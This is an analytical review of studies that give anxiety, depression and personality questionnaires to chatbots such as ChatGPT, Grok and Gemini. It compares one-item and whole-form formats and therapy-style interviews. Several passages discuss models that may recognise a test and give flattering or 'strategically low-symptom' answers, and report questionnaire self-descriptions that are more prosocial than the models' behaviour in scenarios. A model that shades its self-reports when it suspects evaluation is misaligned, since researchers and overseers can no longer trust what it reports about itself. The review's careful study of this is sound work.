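Models gave significantly healthier answers in 14 of the 16 comparisons when they received the whole questionnaire at once. Both exceptions were on the AUDIT, where GPT-4o barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. The pattern also differed between model families. The reasoning model o1 had the smallest shifts on anxiety and depression but the largest on drinking, so no single correction would make the two formats comparable.

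Some of the effect sizes look very large. GPT-4o mini's drop on the GAD-7 has a Cohen's d of 8.63 because the 100 scores within each format were so similar. Dividing the drop by the human standard deviation instead gives 2.4. O'Malley recommends treating the 100 trials as repeated samples from a nearly fixed set of answers, not as 100 respondents. Some models refused items about self-harm, and O'Malley repeated those requests until there were 100 complete sheets. If refusals were more common in one format, this could have affected the comparison.

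O'Malley considers test recognition the simplest explanation, largely because of the naming experiment by Salecha and colleagues, but accepts that the design can't confirm it. A whole questionnaire may also push the model towards a more clinical style of writing, or its mix of items may pull the answers towards the middle of the scale. The AUDIT results count against the pull towards the middle as a complete explanation, since the isolated answers there were low in one model family and high in the other. O'Malley suggests placing each item among neutral filler questions to vary the amount of information about the test while keeping the prompt the same length.

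More recent models still tend to have desirable profiles. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Its average for extraversion, 3.10, was close to the human average of 3.18. The comparison gives one average per trait, so it can't show whether changing the number of items per prompt would change GPT-5's answers.

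Recent studies of related methods have had other aims. *SCBO* (2026) groups related survey questions into batches to predict particular people's answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) measures how much Big Five scores change under different instructions. It also introduces a questionnaire that pairs statements of similar desirability, so a model can't improve its image by choosing the more admirable one.

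### Whether the one-item score is truer

The one-item score may not be closer to the truth, although calling the shift a bias suggests that it is. GPT-4's one-item score for neuroticism gives some reason for doubt because, at 2.87, it is close to 3, the middle of the scale. A model that always answered 3 would score exactly 3 on every trait, and one that answered at random would score 3 on average. GPT-4 may have given uninformative answers to isolated statements and more definite ones when a batch made the task clearer. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened or whether GPT-4 was honestly describing itself as moderate. The individual answers would help, especially if GPT-4 often chose the middle option for isolated statements but rarely did in a batch.

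O'Malley's prompts asked for a random member of the public, so human averages provide a rough standard for judging which score is better. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the average from the whole questionnaire is closer to the human average than the one from isolated items, although one of these is almost a tie. With isolated GAD-7 items, every model averaged at least 13, yet only about 2.5% of the German sample studied by Kliem and colleagues scored 12 or more. Most people report few symptoms, so healthier answers were also more realistic. O'Malley gives the human averages only for orientation, since they come from particular populations and the prompt specified no age, sex or country. Even so, an ordinary population is unlikely to average 13 on the GAD-7.

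A much larger comparison gave a similar result. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) had ten models simulate 7,530 participants in an American election survey. The participants had rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The models received the questions in isolation, one after another in a conversation, or all in one prompt. Kreutner and colleagues compared the simulated answers with the real ones using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the human distribution.

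For eight of the ten models, asking all the questions in one prompt gave a closer match than asking them separately. For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, the distance fell from 14.73 to 13.56, or about 8%. The two exceptions were small models with four billion parameters. The match improved for the distribution of answers within groups of people, but the accuracy of individual predictions hardly changed. The questions were about political attitudes, and the models answered as assigned people, so the result doesn't show which format better describes a chatbot, but it does show that asking questions separately isn't always more accurate.

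Sandhan and colleagues also found that when GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters, the characters' Big Five scores were slightly closer to human ratings if the prompt included the models' earlier answers. The average error fell by 0.37 points, from about 6.8 to 6.4, while choosing answers at random gave an error of 8.2.

The natural standard for a model's self-description is its behaviour, and the behavioural evidence is more favourable to Salecha and colleagues. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares questionnaire scores with the probabilities that models assign to different replies in described scenarios. The models looked more prosocial in the questionnaires than in the scenarios. When the researchers rewrote 84 personality and values items so that what each one measured was less obvious, the questionnaire scores agreed better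 with the scenario results.

This supports the idea that recognisable test items produce flattering answers that don't carry over to other replies. However, the researchers changed the wording of the items, not the number per prompt. What a standard item measures can be obvious even when the item appears alone. Software that compares the meanings of sentences matched 77 to 81% of the original items to the attribute they were meant to measure. A single statement about worrying therefore shows which answer is more flattering, even if it doesn't show that it belongs to a test. A direct test would compare GPT-4's one-item and 20-item scores with its replies in the same scenarios.

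## Symptom questionnaires given both ways to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini

O'Malley's models answered health questionnaires as imagined members of the public, whereas Khadangi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg asked chatbots about themselves, after a long conversation in which each chatbot played a therapy client. They published the study in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in July 2026. In the first part of the study, which produced ChatGPT's anxiety scores of 12 and 0, they gave a large set of clinical questionnaires to chatbots from three companies, both one question at a time and all at once, and compared the results.

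### From therapy questions to 22 questionnaires

The researchers told each model that it was the client and they were the therapist. They then asked it open questions from a public list written for therapists, about early experiences, relationships, failure, self-criticism and hopes for the future. They reassured the model with lines such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". They never suggested that its training had been traumatic, but if a model brought up its developers or its safety tests, they asked follow-up questions. According to The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026), the sessions ran over four weeks, with breaks of hours or days between them.

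Gemini and Grok readily took up the role. Gemini compared its pre-training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and its post-training to life with strict parents. Grok described a tug-of-war between curiosity and constraint. ChatGPT was more guarded and talked mostly about its users. These answers matter for the test scores because a model that has just described a constant fear of being wrong will probably then report worrying often.

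After the open questions, the researchers gave each model 22 questionnaires, all in both formats. The questionnaires covered anxiety, worry, depression, attention problems, autistic traits, compulsions, mania, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), shame, aggression, empathy and personality. The researchers asked each model to stay in the client role and answer as honestly as possible about its typical experience.

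The tests covered seven product modes, all from late 2025: ChatGPT Instant, Standard and Extended Thinking, which ran GPT-5-class models; Grok 4 Expert and 4 Fast Beta; and Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Fast.

### The scores

The table shows five of the instruments, with the item-by-item score first and the whole-questionnaire score second. They are the GAD-7, the Penn State Worry Questionnaire (PSWQ), the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ), which measures autistic traits, and the Trauma Related Shame Inventory (TRSI).

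| Product mode | GAD-7 (0–21) | PSWQ (16–80) | EPDS (0–30) | AQ (0–50) | TRSI (0–72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Extended | 12 → 0 | 80 → 16 | 15 → 0 | 31 → 13 | 3 → 1 |
| ChatGPT Standard | 7 → 0 | 47 → 16 | 13 → 0 | 16 → 7 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok Expert | 7 → 0 | 27 → 16 | 10 → 0 | 25 → 24 | 47 → 1 |
| Grok Fast | 7 → 7 | 51 → 46 | 6 → 8 | 15 → 40 | 1 → 12 |
| Gemini Pro | 15 → 19 | 76 → 80 | 22 → 16 | 38 → 33 | 72 → 66 |
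| Gemini Fast | 7 → 16 | 49 → 76 | 12 → 11 | 21 → 30 | 1 → 49 |

The largest change is in ChatGPT Extended's worry score on the PSWQ, which was 80 when the items were given one at a time and 16 when they were given all at once. These are the highest and lowest possible totals. A respondent can score 16 only by answering the reverse-keyed items in the opposite direction from the others. ChatGPT Extended's depression score on the EPDS also fell, from 15 to 0. In people, a score of 10 or more may indicate depression.

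Gemini's anxiety scores rose instead when it was given the whole form. Gemini Pro went from 15, the bottom of the severe band, to 19. Gemini Fast went from mild anxiety to severe, and its shame score rose from 1 to 49. Health anxiety, which is not in the table, rose even more steeply, from 9 to 43 out of 54 for Gemini Pro and from 8 to 38 for Gemini Fast. These increases suggest that the whole form does not simply encourage every model to look well.

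ChatGPT Instant, which is not in the table, scored 0 on the GAD-7 even with one question per turn, compared with 7 for Standard and 12 for Extended. Scores for autistic traits rose in the same order, from 10 to 16 to 31. The mode that reasons longest may develop the client role more fully before it answers each question. But three scores per questionnaire are weak evidence for this, and Grok's worry scores showed the opposite pattern, with 27 for Expert and 51 for Fast.

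### The split does not follow the companies

The main result was that ChatGPT and Grok gave low-symptom answers when they got a whole questionnaire at once, but Gemini did not. We can check this with the 14 scales that measure symptoms or autistic traits and have a single total. The next table shows how many of these totals fell, stayed the same or rose when the model got the whole form instead of one question at a time, and how many whole-form totals were the lowest possible.

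| Product mode | Fell | Same | Rose | At the lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Extended | 13 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| ChatGPT Standard | 12 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Grok Expert | 13 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Grok Fast | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini Fast | 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |

The headline fits the two ChatGPT modes and Grok Expert well, but not Grok Fast, which reported more symptoms on most scales when given the whole form at once. Its score for autistic traits rose from 15 to 40, well above the usual human screening threshold of 32, and its score on the RAADS-14, a shorter autism screen, rose from 3 to 25. In both tables, Grok Fast's results are more like Gemini Fast's than Grok Expert's.

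Gemini Pro scored lower on nine of the fourteen scales when given the whole form at once, so it usually looked slightly healthier that way. But those scores fell from very high levels, and none came near the minimum. Its dissociation score, for example, dropped from 88 to 54 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Some scores do not fit the headline result, even in the three modes that generally do. Grok Expert's dissociation score rose from 0 to 32, just above the value of 30 that clinicians sometimes use as a reference point for pathological dissociation, and its AQ score hardly changed. ChatGPT Extended's score on a self-rated mania scale also rose, but only from 0 to 1. Khadangi and colleagues also report an isolated high RAADS-14 score for ChatGPT Instant, while the other two ChatGPT modes never scored above 5 on that test.

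The company therefore does not predict the result, and neither does the amount of reasoning. Gemini Pro is a reasoning model, and it scored 19 out of 21 for anxiety. ChatGPT Extended and Grok Expert may have settled on healthy answers while reasoning about the whole form, but that explanation doesn't fit Gemini Pro. Some difference in post-training may explain why the modes scored differently, but the scores alone aren't enough to identify it.

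On the empathy questionnaires, where a high score is desirable, the same modes scored higher when they saw the whole form. ChatGPT Extended went from 32 to 61 out of 80 on one, and Grok Expert from 46 to 63 out of 64 on another. Across the questionnaires, these modes' scores therefore moved in the desirable direction rather than always downwards, as social desirability bias would predict. GPT-4's scores did the same when Salecha and colleagues put more Big Five items in each prompt. Grok Fast again went the other way, scoring lower on both empathy tests.

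### A neuroticism result that does not fit

Khadangi and colleagues describe all three model families as low in neuroticism by human standards, which seems to contradict the rest of the battery. Neuroticism is the tendency to worry and to feel anxious or low, so a person with Gemini Pro's worry scores of 76 and 80 should be high in it. On a separate personality test, 16Personalities, ChatGPT and Gemini mostly came out as "turbulent", the test's label for people who are self-conscious and sensitive to stress.

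The direction of scoring may explain this. Some Big Five tests report emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, so a low score means a lot of worry. If the values labelled neuroticism are really stability scores, they agree with the symptom scales and the description reverses their meaning. Otherwise, Gemini endorsed nearly every statement about worrying on one questionnaire and rejected similar statements on another. The paper refers to the published scoring rules but doesn't state whether a high or low score on this scale means calm. Until someone rescores the original answers, the low values are poor evidence that the models are emotionally stable.

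### What the comparison can't settle

The paper does not report how many runs produced each score. The totals in the table are all whole numbers, which suggests single runs, since averages over several runs would usually include fractions. If so, the table doesn't show whether Gemini Fast's rise from 7 to 16 on the GAD-7 would happen again if the test were repeated.

Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern for ChatGPT Extended, whose scores fell on 13 of 14 scales. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, and the scales were independent, the probability of at least 13 falls would be

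(14 + 1) / 2^14 ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. But the scales are probably not independent. The paper does not state whether each questionnaire had its own conversation. If a model took several in a row, its answers to the first were in the context for the next, and one healthy start could have pulled down all the later scores. In that case, the 13 falling scores are closer to one observation than to 13. The best reason to believe the ChatGPT result is that O'Malley found the same direction in four other OpenAI models, with 100 answer sheets per condition. No comparable study covers Grok or Gemini.

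The order in which the models received the two formats is also unclear. If a model answered the GAD-7 one item at a time and then received the whole form in the same conversation, it would have seen its earlier answers to the same seven questions and might have repeated or corrected them. In the reverse order, it would already have seen the complete form, so it could have recognised the item-by-item version from the first question. Separate conversations would avoid both problems, but each would need the same therapy talk beforehand, and the open answers would differ between conversations. The 2026 version describes balanced conditions and randomisation for a later set of 525 sessions, but the researchers state that the two-format scores are separate from that set.

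The researchers also used the consumer versions of the products, so they could not set the temperature or see the hidden instructions that companies add to a conversation. Companies update these products without notice, so a product could have changed between the two formats during the four weeks. The researchers turned off memory and personalisation in the later sessions, but it is unclear whether they did so in the first part. With memory on, a product might carry the therapy role from one conversation into another.

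Several of the questionnaires suit language models poorly, even compared with others used in this field. Two of them are not self-report instruments, although the study describes them all that way. Parents fill in the Vanderbilt, one of the attention scales, about their children, and clinicians fill in the Young Mania Rating Scale about their patients. Of the two depression scales, one was written for new mothers and the other for older people. Rewording the items that assume a body is a modest change for most questionnaires, but almost all the items in the health anxiety inventory assume one. Gemini Pro's score of 43 out of 54 on that inventory is hard to interpret because the model cannot fall ill.

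Comparing the scores with human cut-offs makes them look dramatic but adds no information. ChatGPT Extended's AQ score of 31 is one point below the screening threshold, and Grok Expert's dissociation score of 32 is two points above the usual reference value. Nothing about the models changes at those values, and a second run could easily put either score on the other side. How much a score changes between formats is more informative than the band it falls in, because the scores from both formats come from the same product and scoring rules.

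### How "strategically low-symptom" became "near the healthy end"

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Khadangi and colleagues wrote that whole questionnaires often led ChatGPT and Grok to recognise the instruments and produce "strategically low-symptom" answers. The phrase means both that the scores were low and that the models lowered them on purpose because they knew what the test was.

News reports repeated both. In *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*, The Decoder wrote that the two models "produced strategically 'healthy' answers" and connected this with earlier findings that language models behave differently when they suspect an evaluation. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study did not test it. The study showed that the models often named the questionnaire and that their scores were low, but not that one caused the other.

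The earlier text was also hard to reconcile with its own abstract. It gave four reasons for thinking that the models were doing more than playing a part, one of which was that a model's picture of itself stayed recognisable whether it saw single items or whole questionnaires. But according to the abstract, the format could determine whether ChatGPT and Grok reported symptoms at all. The two statements are compatible only if the "picture of itself" means the stories each model told in answer to the open questions. Those stories came before the questionnaires, so the format could hardly have changed them.

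Another of the four reasons was that the themes of the stories matched the extreme test scores, with worry, shame and dissociation prominent in both. The match holds for Gemini Pro but not for Grok, which scored 0 for dissociation in both modes when given one question at a time, or for Gemini Fast, which scored 1 out of 72 for shame in the same format.

The July 2026 version drops the word "strategically". It says ChatGPT and Grok "produced answers concentrated near the healthy end of the scale", which describes the scores without assigning a motive. The new abstract does not mention the comparison of formats. The researchers still call the lower scores consistent with the models' recognition of the instruments, but they add that Gemini often went on reporting symptoms after identifying a questionnaire. This weakens the original claim considerably, because if Gemini can name the test and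 still report severe anxiety, recognition alone does not produce healthy answers. A later experiment by the same group also suggests this. The models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions and still scored anywhere from 0 to the severe band.

The revision describes Grok's profile as comparatively stable, although Grok Expert's shame score fell from 47 to 1 and its score on a questionnaire about mystical experiences fell from the maximum of 150 to 0. It also doesn't report how often each mode recognised each questionnaire in this first part, so it is unclear whether the low scores came from the same runs in which the model named the test.

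In September 2026, two months after the revised version appeared, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA repeated the older wording about strategically healthy answers in *ChatGPT, Grok і Gemini пройшли психотерапію* (2026). It added that Gemini had not tried to hide its scores and that the therapy sessions had broken down the models' protective barriers. This presents a difference between two ways of giving a questionnaire as concealment and confession, and treats the higher scores as the true ones, though the table gives no reason to prefer them.

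The study's best-known term, "synthetic psychopathology", changed in a similar way. In the earlier text it meant structured, testable self-descriptions that resemble distress and are stable enough to study clinically. The researchers did not think the models suffer, but proposed that they had learned internal models of themselves. In the 2026 version, the term is a label for distress-related self-descriptions that prompts can elicit and experiments can alter, and the researchers make no claim about what happens inside the model. The new definition is easier to defend, partly because it no longer requires the descriptions to be stable, and one product's score can go from the top of a worry scale to the bottom. "Psychopathology" still suggests an illness, though, and readers who see the term without its definition will probably assume that someone has diagnosed one.

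### Claude's refusal

Khadangi and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude the same role and questionnaires. It repeatedly declined to be the client and said it had no feelings. It would not treat the questionnaires as measures of an inner life, and it turned the conversation back to the wellbeing of the person asking. The earlier version of the paper adds that Claude flagged the exercise as a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules), which The Decoder also reported. The paper does not specify which Claude model gave these replies.

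The researchers treat Claude's refusal as a comparison case. In the earlier text they argued that, since Claude refused, the trauma stories could not come from the therapy questions alone and must depend on the particular model. They are right that the model matters, because the same questions produced different behaviour in different products. But the refusal does not show that the other models were describing a lasting self rather than playing the part they had been given.

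A refusal should be treated as a missing value. Scoring it as 0 would make Claude look like the healthiest respondent in the study, even though it never answered the questions. In the researchers' later experiment, the data for one session contained a 0 although the model had declined all seven GAD-7 items. They rightly excluded that 0 from the averages.

Partial refusals are harder to handle. Suppose a model's answers to five GAD-7 items total 8 points, and it declines the other two, about relaxing and sitting still, because it has no body. Counting the refusals as 0 gives a score of 8, in the mild band. Assuming that the missing items would have matched the average of the others gives 8 × 7/5 = 11.2, in the moderate band. Repeating the question until the model gives a number, as O'Malley did with some items, produces a third score, which includes answers the model first declined to give.

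Claude's refusal also makes the zeros from ChatGPT and Grok Expert harder to interpret. A model that answers "Not at all" because it has no feelings to report is scored as perfectly calm, while Claude, which declined for the same reason, is missing from the table. Neither format offered a reply such as "does not apply to me", which would have distinguished a model without symptoms from one that cannot have them.

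Despite this refusal, Claude can be tested with questionnaires. Versions of Claude answered the Big Five items of Salecha and colleagues and the work survey of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, where the prompts did not ask it to be a patient. The role in the prompt can therefore affect whether a model gives a score at all, and a ranking of models by their symptoms includes only the models that answered as patients.

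## The same anxiety test under four styles of interview

Every chatbot in the two-format battery answered as a therapy client, so the scores can't show how much of the reported anxiety came from that role. In experiment I1, added in the July 2026 version of the study, Khadangi and colleagues changed the role but kept the format fixed. They gave the GAD-7 item by item in every session, after one of four styles of interview.

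### Four prompts and one questionnaire

I1 had 100 sessions, 25 for each style. Five product variants (ChatGPT Instant, ChatGPT Thinking, Grok Expert, Grok Fast and Gemini Flash) each supplied five sessions per style. Each session was a new conversation, and the opening prompt set the style:

- In warm therapy, the model was the client. The researcher, as therapist, promised to help it feel "safe, supported, and heard" and replied to its answers with validation.
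- In the neutral interview, the model was a "respondent". The prompt asked it to use the first person where natural, avoid emotional reassurance and leave out unnecessary narrative.
- In cognitive therapy, the model was again the client. After each answer, the researcher asked it to find something that sounded like a "global negative belief", phrase it in a more balanced way and restate the answer.
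- The fourth style, which the researchers call the boundary condition, began as a therapy interview. But if it would be misleading for the model to present itself as having feelings, psychiatric symptoms or an inner life, the prompt told it to say so clearly. It should then describe its constraints and design without clinical language.

Every style used the same thirteen open questions, which covered the model's earliest "days", a time it felt it had "failed", its "inner critic" and what it avoids thinking about. Two unrelated tasks, calculating a train's speed and summarising *Cinderella*, came after the tenth question. The GAD-7 followed, with its published wording about the last two weeks. At the end, the researchers asked whether the model had recognised the test and could name it.

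### From the floor to the clinical range

| Style | Average GAD-7 score | Moderate or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapy | 13.1 | 80% | 32% |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% | 40% |
| Neutral interview | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

The last row covers 24 sessions because the model declined all seven items in one other session. The neutral average of 0.04 means that the 25 neutral sessions scored one point in total, out of a possible 525.

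Khadangi and colleagues report a Hedges' g of 4.68 for the difference between warm therapy and the boundary condition. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The value is so large partly because the boundary scores did not vary at all, which lowers the pooled standard deviation. The reported g implies that the warm therapy scores had a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The two averages are about 3.4 of those standard deviations apart, which is still a very large difference.

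Every variant reached the moderate range in at least four of its five cognitive therapy sessions, since only one of the 25 sessions scored below 10. This includes ChatGPT Instant, which had scored 0 as a therapy client in the earlier battery, and both Grok modes, which had scored 7. Scores were higher on all seven items in both therapy styles, most of all on worry and trouble relaxing.

The exact scores are less dependable than the contrast between styles. Warm therapy resembles the procedure of the earlier battery, where the closest matching modes averaged about 6 when they received one item per turn. In I1 they averaged 13.1. The cause is unclear, because the open questions and the wording of the GAD-7 had changed and the companies may have updated their products. But a score that can double between two similar interviews should not be quoted as a particular chatbot's anxiety level.

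### What recognition can and can't explain

The models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, including the one in which the model declined to answer it, so giving the items one at a time does not hide a test this short. Recognizing the test is also not enough to make a model report few symptoms, since 44 of the 50 therapy sessions ended in the moderate or severe range. Recognition was the same in every condition, so it can't explain why the scores differed.

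The recognition question came after the seventh answer, which weakens this argument somewhat, because it doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while answering. The model may have identified the GAD-7 immediately from the published instruction and first item, or it may have worked out the name only when asked, with the whole test in its context. In the second case, I1 would show only that being able to recognise a test doesn't guarantee a low score. Researchers could ask the question after the first item in some sessions and after the third or fifth in others. They could also name the test in advance, as Salecha and colleagues did with GPT-4.

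In the earlier battery, Khadangi and colleagues used both formats but only the client role. In I1, they used four interview styles but gave the questions only one at a time. Giving the whole form after a neutral interview would be particularly useful for Gemini, whose anxiety scores rose when it was given the whole form as a client. If Gemini scored 0 in that condition, it would mean the earlier rise depended on the therapy role. This combination would reveal less about ChatGPT, whose neutral scores are already at or near 0 and can hardly fall further.

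### More than a change of tone

The boundary prompt tells the model not to present itself as having psychiatric symptoms, which comes close to telling it to score zero. A model that follows this instruction can hardly report feeling nervous nearly every day. The zeros under this prompt show that the products follow instructions, as they probably would have with any questionnaire.

The neutral interview is a better comparison because its prompt did not invite the model to deny having feelings. But it differed from warm therapy in several ways. The model was a respondent instead of a client, the interviewer was not a therapist, the replies were less warm, and the answers were supposed to be six to ten sentences long instead of eight to twelve. I1 can't show which of these changes lowered the score.

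The model's own answers may have affected its GAD-7 score as much as the prompt did. By the first GAD-7 item in a warm therapy session, the model had written more than 100 sentences describing itself. The researchers coded the open answers for themes without seeing the condition labels. Emotional themes, such as shame, fear of replacement and worth that depends on being useful, appeared 1.78 times per answer in warm therapy and 2.39 times in cognitive therapy, compared with 0.40 in the neutral interview and 0.27 in the boundary condition. Technical themes, such as training and constraints, were somewhat more common in the two low-scoring styles. The model could see its open answers during the GAD-7, so the interview style may have affected the score mainly through them.

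The cognitive therapy results complicate this explanation. The restated answers contained fewer themes than the originals (28% fewer according to the main results, 37% according to the discussion) and about as many as answers in the neutral interview. If the most recent text determined the score, these sessions should have scored lower than warm therapy, but they scored slightly higher. However, the original answers were still in the context, and the researcher had asked the model thirteen times to find a negative belief in them, which presupposes that it has such beliefs. The model didn't take the GAD-7 before restating its answers, so the experiment can't show whether restating them raised or lowered its score.

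An experiment with small open models supports the view that self-reports can depend almost entirely on the visible text. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes changing the internal activity of models with seven or eight billion parameters to induce a state corresponding to pain. The models almost never named the state as pain. Reports made with the state re-applied fell into the same category as reports based on the text alone in at least 98.7% of trials. Much larger products may behave differently. A simple way to test them would be to give the GAD-7 straight after the opening prompt, without the thirteen questions, or to place a transcript from a neutral interview before a warm therapist's questionnaire.

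### Anxiety scores that follow a text

Other researchers had already shown that a short text can raise a model's anxiety score without an interview. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave twelve models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire, presenting each item separately. Six models answered consistently enough when the researchers changed the order of the options and the wording of the items. The researchers then placed a text of about 100 words before each item. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these texts, some about things that made them feel anxious and some about neutral facts.

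All six models scored higher after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. Because each item was in a separate prompt, copying earlier answers can't explain the difference. The questionnaire was also a trait version, meant to measure how anxious a person generally is, which one paragraph should not change much. Compared with no text, the anxious texts raised the scores of only four models. The other two, GPT-3 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, were the only ones not trained on human feedback, and they already averaged above 3 on a four-point scale.

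Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the texts affected behaviour, using ambiguous questions that can reveal stereotypes about age, race and other characteristics. Anxious and neutral texts made biased answers more likely by about the same amount. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores were associated with slightly more bias, though not in GPT-4 or Claude-1. The emotional content of the texts therefore affected questionnaire scores much more clearly than it affected behaviour.

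In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a 20-item questionnaire about current anxiety, scored from 20 to 80, again with one item per prompt. Without any other text, it averaged 30.8, which counts as little or no anxiety in a person. After first-person accounts of traumatic events, each about 300 words long, it averaged 67.8, well above the threshold of 45 for high anxiety. The average was lowest for a car accident, at 61.6, and highest for a military trauma, at 77.2. When a relaxation exercise followed the traumatic account, the average fell to 44.4, removing about 63% of the increase. Neutral texts raised the score less than any traumatic account and lowered it less than any relaxation exercise.

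Ben-Zion and colleagues call GPT-4's "state anxiety" a metaphor. Their design leaves it unclear whose anxiety the answers describe. After a first-person account of an ambush, the item "I am tense" reads naturally as a statement by the narrator, and GPT-4 may have continued in that voice. If so, the relaxation exercise would lower the score because the narrator had done it too.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (November 2026), Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. All four models' scores rose after the traumatic accounts and fell after the exercises, so the result is not unique to GPT-4. They then asked whether the result is evidence of an anxiety-like state. A model could produce the same scores by extrapolating from published descriptions of how people answer anxiety questionnaires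 after a trauma.

To test this, Schulz and Scheuber had three models from developers other than OpenAI read the original texts and predict how a healthy adult would score after each. All three predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall, but not the scores for each separate combination of texts. The models' statements that they did not know the study are weak evidence about their training data. Schulz and Scheuber conclude that the experiment can't distinguish a state from a continuation of the text. They don't rule out a state, because a model that had one might give exactly the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores also fell further after the exercises than any forecast predicted, which they consider a reason to study its internal workings.

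Researchers could apply the same method to I1 by showing another company's model the four opening prompts, with or without the open answers, and asking it to predict each GAD-7 score. Most readers would probably expect a high score after warm therapy and a score near zero after the boundary prompt. The almost perfect zero in the neutral interview is harder to predict. No independent replication of I1 appears to have been published.

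Framing has much less effect when the prompt already specifies who is answering. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) gave models patient profiles and had them complete questionnaires in either a clinical or a narrative framing. The clinical framing raised scores on an eight-item depression scale by only 0.32 points on average, and the largest shift for any model was 0.74 points. The GAD-7 showed a similar pattern. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, models playing a healthy person scored near the bottom of an eating-disorder scale, while scores without an assigned persona covered almost the whole range, depending on the model. These results suggest that the styles in I1 had such a large effect because they determined which character was answering.

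### Removing the conversation history

If the distressed answers build on one another, they should weaken when the model can't see the earlier part of the interview. Khadangi and colleagues tested this in M1, a companion experiment with 200 sessions. They independently varied whether the setting was therapy or an autobiographical interview, whether the interviewer was warm or neutral, and whether the model kept the conversation history. In sessions without the history, they asked each of the eleven open questions in a new conversation. They counted the themes in the open answers, such as training, evaluation, shame and constraints, but did not include the GAD-7.

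Removing the history made little difference overall, with a pooled g of 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). This interval excludes an average effect of half a standard deviation in either direction, but not one of 0.3. The effect also varied between products, and Grok Fast clearly produced more themes when it kept the history.

History did change how the interviews developed. The number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 with each question when the model could see the conversation, and fell by 0.037 when it couldn't. From the first question to the tenth, the two trends diverge by about 0.7 themes per answer. The researchers conclude that history amplifies a pattern that also occurs without it.

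They also point out that both conditions began with the same average of 2.33 themes, which shows that the themes don't need a long conversation to appear. The averages should have matched, because at the first question neither condition had any history and the models were answering the same question after the same opening prompt. The match is therefore not evidence about the effect of history.

The last question asked the model to return to the earlier conversation and describe which themes kept repeating. Models in the condition without history had no earlier conversation to return to, but their answers still contained 75% as many themes as those from models that could see one. The themes may be readily available to the models. The result also shows how easily models give an account of themselves when a question assumes they have one to give.

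M1 can't show whether the high anxiety scores in I1 would persist without the conversation history. Each new conversation repeated the opening prompt, so the role remained even when the history was removed. The theme count also combines emotional and technical content, so it can stay the same even when the answers become much less distressed. In I1, the theme totals in the boundary and neutral styles were still about 80% and 76% of the warm therapy total, while the GAD-7 score fell from 13.1 to almost zero.

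M1 varied warmth and therapy separately, which helps answer a question that I1 left open. The therapy setting increased the number of themes (g = 0.50), whereas warmth reduced it slightly on average and greatly for Gemini. If anxiety scores behave similarly, the client role contributed more to the high scores in I1 than the therapist's warmth did.

### Role-play or a stable pattern

Khadangi and colleagues think the models have a stable tendency to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation, constraint and the need to be useful. They call this tendency an "alignment conflict schema". They think the style of interview determines whether the models express these themes as shame and fear or as technical description.

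Their evidence is how often the themes returned when the conditions changed. The themes appeared in new conversations, and in a performance review with no therapist or client. When the researchers banned words such as "training" and "alignment", explicit training terms fell from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%, but themes of shame stayed at about 43%. Partway through other interviews, the researchers told the model that its history involved no shame, fear or punishment, and the number of themes did not detectably fall. Gemini's answers also contained more shame, and Grok's more vigilance. If the models were only imitating a standard therapy patient, one might expect more variety in the themes and less consistency within each product.

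If the model is role-playing, it works out what sort of person would be speaking and writes what that person would say. The opening prompts gave it the part of the client "as ChatGPT" or "as Gemini", and nearly everything a chatbot can truthfully include in its biography concerns training, evaluation and rules. The questions encouraged the rest of what it said. The question that produced the most themes was about how the model relates to people who evaluate or rely on it, and the performance review included a question about which failures it worried about. Different products could each play the same part in their own consistent way.

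The role-play reading can also explain why the correction seemed to fail. The correction described the model's operation as technical and task-focused, but technical descriptions of training and constraints count towards the theme total, so a model could follow the correction completely without lowering the total. The correction also mentioned shame and punishment, which, as Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge, may have prompted the model to discuss them again.

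The researchers rated ten of their results against both readings. They judged nine to be consistent with a stable pattern. For role-play, they rated three as consistent and seven as mixed or undetermined, so none contradicts it. In the text, however, they list the performance review and the change to third-person answers among the results that role-play can't explain, even though they rated both as consistent with it. They rated the boundary condition's GAD-7 scores as consistent with both readings, so those scores can't be used to choose between them.

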